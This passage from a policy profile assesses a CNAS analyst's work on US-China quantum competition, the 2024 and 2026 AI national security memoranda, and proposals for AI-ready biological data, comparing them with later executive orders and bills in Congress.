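Official interest in the competition has grown. Federici (2025) wrote a report on it, *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026. One of them, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026), describes other nations as moving quickly to challenge American leadership, much as Howell had. There is no evidence that her work led to any of these measures, and others were calling for many of the same things.

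The innovation order most closely matches Howell's earliest proposal, from January 2023, which called for sharing information about threats with companies and universities. The order requires the FBI to propose a larger counterintelligence team for quantum research that would share this information, according to Jenner & Block's *Two New Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (2026).

Her call for an international body has had a more limited response. The order directs the Secretary of State to align existing partnerships with its quantum priorities. These partnerships include Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for chips, AI computing and critical minerals. This could achieve some of what Howell wanted, but it would not create the dedicated quantum organisation she proposed.

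Howell's assessment of supply-chain problems has held up better than her hopes for fixing them. Vidal Bustamante and Burke found in March 2026 that the United States still had gaps in manufacturing and relied on foreign suppliers, including China. In January, an article in Just Security (2026) reported that less than 12% of federal quantum funding supported domestic manufacturing and the technologies that quantum systems depend on. The June order makes a resilient supply chain a priority, but Jenner & Block notes that much of what it requires is planning, not funded programmes.

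The shortage of workers also persists. At a House hearing in January 2026, officials warned that training programmes were still not producing enough people, according to The Quantum Insider's *Experts Tell U.S. Lawmakers Quantum’s Next Bottleneck Isn’t Hardware* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Quantum Computing* that agencies were still assessing their workforce efforts, and recommended updating the national quantum strategy. The innovation order requires an update by late December 2026 and includes support for the workforce.

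Congress has acted more slowly than the president. The National Quantum Initiative Act expired in 2023, and Congress had still not renewed it by June 2026 (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). Howell had called renewal essential to American leadership. If SCSP is right, the United States has so far kept its lead without renewal, though that lead may have narrowed.

Trump's other order addresses the risk that quantum computers will break encryption, the threat Howell called the most concerning. According to Jenner & Block, it gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect data sent by their most important systems with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and until the end of 2031 to do the same for digital signatures. The previous target was around 2035. Proposed rules would give government contractors until the end of 2030. Howell often cited the danger to encryption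 when arguing for American leadership, but neither the main recommendations of *The Quest for Qubits* nor her requests for the first 100 days included a faster upgrade.

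## AI policy and biological data

Howell has written more about the workers, chips and data that AI depends on than about AI itself. Her most direct comments on AI policy date from October 2024. In 2026 she argued in two co-written articles that the United States needs better biological data for training AI models.

### The 2024 memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage its risks. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading AI models before their release. The testers were to check, among other things, whether the models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons.

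The White House's economic advisers had to analyse the market for AI talent, and intelligence officials had to suggest better ways to spot foreign threats to the AI and chip industries. Agencies building AI models with biological data had to support biosecurity work, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The National Science Foundation had to ask universities and publishers for voluntary standards on publishing biological models and datasets that people could misuse.

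CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) came out the next day, with signed comments on the text by Howell and eleven colleagues. They mostly welcomed the memorandum but doubted that the government would follow through. Chilukuri wrote that its success depended on whether the next administration made it a priority. Scharre thought a lead of 18 to 24 months over Chinese developers would be worth little if the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

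Howell signed three of the comments. In one, on ethics, she warned that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology could widen global inequality, invade people's privacy and put them out of work. She argued that the first country to develop these tools would have an advantage in deciding whether they promoted or undermined democratic values. She cited the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance system in Xinjiang as an example and concluded that the United States had to reassert its technological leadership without delay.

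That conclusion addresses only part of her list. American leadership might limit the spread of Chinese surveillance tools, but it wouldn't by itself protect jobs or reduce inequality. Chilukuri was more careful in his own comment, writing that leading wasn't enough and that the United States also had to use AI in ways consistent with civil liberties and the laws of war.

In another comment, Howell asked future administrations to extend the talent study to other technologies. She wrote that the quantum industry's shortages were well documented, but that it had no detailed picture of which skills it lacked. Such a study would have helped with the main weakness of "A Battle for Brains", its reliance on broad forecasts. In her remaining comment, Howell made the same claim about Chinese chip espionage that she made to Freethink. She added that the main motive for the spying had once been commercial,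 but that China's wish for technological self-reliance was now probably stronger.

Howell worries about who controls AI and what they do with it. None of her comments deals with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, or with testing models for dangerous abilities. Her colleagues Scharre, Withers and Drexel wrote the comments on accidents and safety testing. Howell's 2026 articles don't discuss alignment either, and none of the recent publications listed in her CNAS biography mentions it in the title.

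On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to buy advanced models quickly from several companies and to set up a reserve of outside AI experts. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House says the Biden memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum's public text includes neither a study of the talent market nor tests for biological risk, though a classified annex was due within 90 days. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies get little guidance on protecting constitutional rights.

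### The case for AI-ready biodata

Biodata is information about how living things are built and how they work. In their February 2026 article in Just Security, Howell and Michelle Holko list DNA, RNA, proteins and metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), uses a broader official definition that also covers metadata, the descriptions attached to the data. Metadata might record the species, the instrument and the conditions of an experiment. Without it, a developer can't tell whether two results differ because of biology or because two laboratories worked differently. Biodata is AI-ready when its metadata and formats are consistent and it is secure enough for developers to train models on it.

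The February article uses AlphaFold to show why data matters. AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The company trained it on structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades. It can predict in minutes a structure that might once have taken years to work out.

Howell and Holko also use AlphaFold as an example of a model trained on "found" data, which nobody had collected with AI in mind. Its great success with such data makes it an awkward example to use in arguing for collecting new data specially for AI. It is better evidence for shared standards, because biologists had put the protein structures it was trained on in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a common format.

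John Wilbanks joined them for the March article in War on the Rocks, where they make a stronger claim. AI-enabled biotechnology also needs computing power, talent and money, but Holko and colleagues call biodata "the binding constraint", meaning that more of the other three would achieve little without better data. They don't demonstrate this, and neither article compares the likely gains from spending on data with those from spending on computing power or laboratories.

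Part of the problem is that investors prefer medicine, where the returns are high. Companies such as Insilico Medicine and Recursion have used AI to help design drugs, but medical data won't necessarily help anyone build a model for precision farming or self-repairing concrete for military airfields. The March article then separates four weaknesses in American biodata, since progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others:

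- **Diversity.** Many genomic datasets come mostly from people of European ancestry, so models trained on them work less well for other populations. Data also needs to cover a range of places, environments and experimental conditions.
- **Quality.** Laboratories label data inconsistently, leave out metadata and use different sampling methods. A larger dataset doesn't help much if these errors hide the biological pattern.
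- **Interoperability.** Databases use different formats and terms, so researchers have to spend time and money reconciling them before they can train a model.
- **Security.** Large collections attract thieves, and poorly protected sequencing machines and laboratory software can expose trade secrets.

### The comparison with China

Howell and her co-authors think China's main advantage is coordination. Its national plans link biotechnology, big data and AI, and the China National GeneBank DataBase combines data from many projects with tools for analysing it. Their main commercial example is prenatal testing, in which companies such as BGI read genetic information on a large scale. They value the Chinese market at about $608 million in 2023 and expect it to exceed $1 billion by the end of the decade.

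The United States has excellent public databases, such as GenBank, and Chinese researchers regularly import data from them. The authors object that Americans designed these databases for storage and open science, not for training AI or developing products. The NSCEB adds that China uses other countries' public data while closing off its own.

The paper also describes weaknesses in the Chinese system. Rapid growth has led to quality control problems, standards vary between sources, and strict rules on human genetic data hinder work with foreign researchers. Centralization can also spread the damage from a security failure. The paper therefore recommends that the United States coordinate better without copying China.

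These concessions weaken the comparison more than the paper acknowledges. Among other faults, it criticizes American data for inconsistent standards and uneven quality. The prenatal testing figures show that a lot of sequencing takes place in China, but not that Chinese companies have used the data to build better AI models.

The March article also cites the NSCEB's warning that the United States has roughly three years to reassert its leadership in biotechnology. The commission published its report in April 2025, nearly a year before the article came out. The commission's agreement with the articles isn't independent support, because Holko has advised it and the February article models its main proposal on one of the commission's.

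### How the proposals would work

The articles propose that the government commission new datasets. Scientists usually collect data to answer a particular question, which leaves gaps for anyone training a general model. Designers of a commissioned dataset would start from what the model needs to learn. For example, researchers could grow plants in variable climates and record their genes, gene activity and development. A model trained on the results might forecast which crops would survive a drought and suggest genes to edit.

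Laboratories would produce this data under standard, auditable conditions, much as drug factories must follow rules on manufacturing quality. They would also avoid near-duplicates, because recording the same protein from thousands of well-known species costs as much as recording new proteins but adds little to a model's training.

Researchers would use sensitive data through a secure portal. They would send their algorithm to where the data is stored and train it there instead of downloading a copy. If several institutions held relevant data, a method called federated learning would let each train the model on its own records and share only the resulting changes to the model. Another method, differential privacy, adds controlled random noise so the results reveal very little about any one person.

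The February article describes three tiers of access. Anyone could use public information, verified researchers could use a controlled collection, and sensitive or proprietary data would have the tightest restrictions. The portal would keep a near real-time record of who was using which data and why. Automatic checks would also flag species or regions with too little data, which would help officials decide what to commission next.

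Finally, the March article calls for binding standards. Anyone who received federal money to produce biodata would have to meet minimum rules on metadata, security and provenance (the record of where data came from). Agencies would enforce the rules mainly through grants and contracts. Congress had already begun to set such standards for data from military research in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026. The law's requirements include tiered cybersecurity safeguards and access controls, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 245*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

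The two articles differ on who should do the work and on how much they ask for:

| Question | February article | March article |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for new datasets? | National laboratories, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and university facilities would produce them | The Department of Energy would fund them, in coordination with NIST, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies |
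| Who runs the portal? | Possibly NIH, the Department of Agriculture or national laboratories | No agency named |
| How binding are the standards? | Principles for describing data in the portal | Conditions of federal funding, set by NIST and the White House science office |
| What would it cost? | No figure | Tens of billions of dollars over a decade |

The NSCEB had already proposed much of this. It wanted the Department of Energy to create a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of entry to the country's datasets, and wanted NIST to define AI-ready data. Under the commission's minimum definition, researchers would provide the raw data, include the results of control experiments, and make the data available to other software within a year of collecting it. The commission also proposed sequencing the plants, animals and microbes on public lands, starting with five national parks, and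 setting up a network of automated "cloud labs".

The cost estimate is the least developed part of the March article. The article argues that tens of billions of dollars isn't extraordinary next to the $27 billion the government requested for biodefence in fiscal year 2026, or a domestic bioeconomy worth $830 billion a year. Those numbers suggest that the country could afford the plan, but not that it is worth the money. The plan would also be a huge increase in spending. Even $20 billion over a decade is $2 billion a year, while NSCEB highlights two increases in a defence bill of $5 million each for AI-ready biological data.

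### Objections and misuse

The March article answers critics who think private companies would build better datasets and that early standards could slow innovation. The authors accept that this is often true in narrow fields. But companies pay for data they can own and profit from soon, so they neglect records that take decades to collect or that mainly benefit the public. This is a good argument for public funding, but it doesn't answer the worry about standards, because a government could pay for data without setting a format too early.

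They take the risk of pooling data more seriously. A large collection would attract spies and criminals, and data that helps scientists design vaccines could also help someone design a biological weapon. They argue that scattered data isn't safe either, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. They want access tiers, audits and "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws. They concede that sending algorithms to the data manages the conflict between openness and security without removing it.

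Recent events support their point about scattered data. Starks (2026) reports in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defenses* that Boston Scientific and Amgen both disclosed cyberattacks within two months. Neither attack involved a national data portal, but a successful attack on a portal could do more damage than an attack on one company.

Misuse is harder to prevent than theft, because a model can be dangerous even if the data behind it never leaks. In his comments on the 2024 memorandum, Caleb Withers wrote that high-quality data for a specific task can greatly improve an AI model's capabilities. If so, a researcher could train a model on sensitive data inside the portal and leave with a new capability without taking any data. The articles don't explain who would decide which trained models could leave. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall,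 McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats the governance of biological data and of biological AI tools as separate subjects. Howell and her co-authors have a fairly detailed plan for governing the data but hardly any plan for governing the tools.

### Bills since March 2026

On 12 March, three days after the second article appeared, Senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give NIST two years to define AI-ready biological data and set standards for federally funded research. Whether a project had to comply would depend partly on the size of its grant and dataset. The idea came from the NSCEB's 2025 report, so the timing is not evidence that Howell's articles influenced the bill.

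The bill addresses the worry about early standards better than the March article does. NIST would have to test the rules on sample datasets, review them every year and avoid asking researchers for more than their resources and expertise allow. Agencies would also need a way to ensure that researchers had enough money to comply. But as of June, AIP's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), an entry in a physics organisation's bill tracker, listed no action on the bill after its introduction.

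The portal is also the subject of a bill, the Web of Biological Data Act, which members of both houses introduced on 11 June. According to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), a national laboratory would have one year to start a pilot and five years to complete the system. Other bills would create the cloud labs and the public lands project.

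In September, Young, Representative Ro Khanna and others proposed protecting biological data as critical infrastructure. Starks reports that the proposal would give the federal cybersecurity agency more staff and have it run joint exercises with biotechnology companies. Howell and her co-authors had also used the term "critical infrastructure", but they wanted public money to build and maintain datasets in addition to the protection from attack that the sponsors propose.

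Congress may act first through the annual defence bill. NSCEB (2026) reported in July that both armed services committees had included several biotechnology provisions in their versions for fiscal year 2027. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the full House's version with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

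House appropriators have also encouraged the State Department to seek data-sharing agreements with allies, including standards for AI-ready data, according to NSCEB. Howell says almost nothing about allies in her biodata articles, although cooperation with them is central to her work on quantum technology.

Even if Congress passed the Web of Biological Data Act immediately, the full system might not be ready until late 2031. The three-year window that Howell and her co-authors cite ends around April 2028. Either the reforms will come too late or, more likely, the three-year deadline is only approximate.
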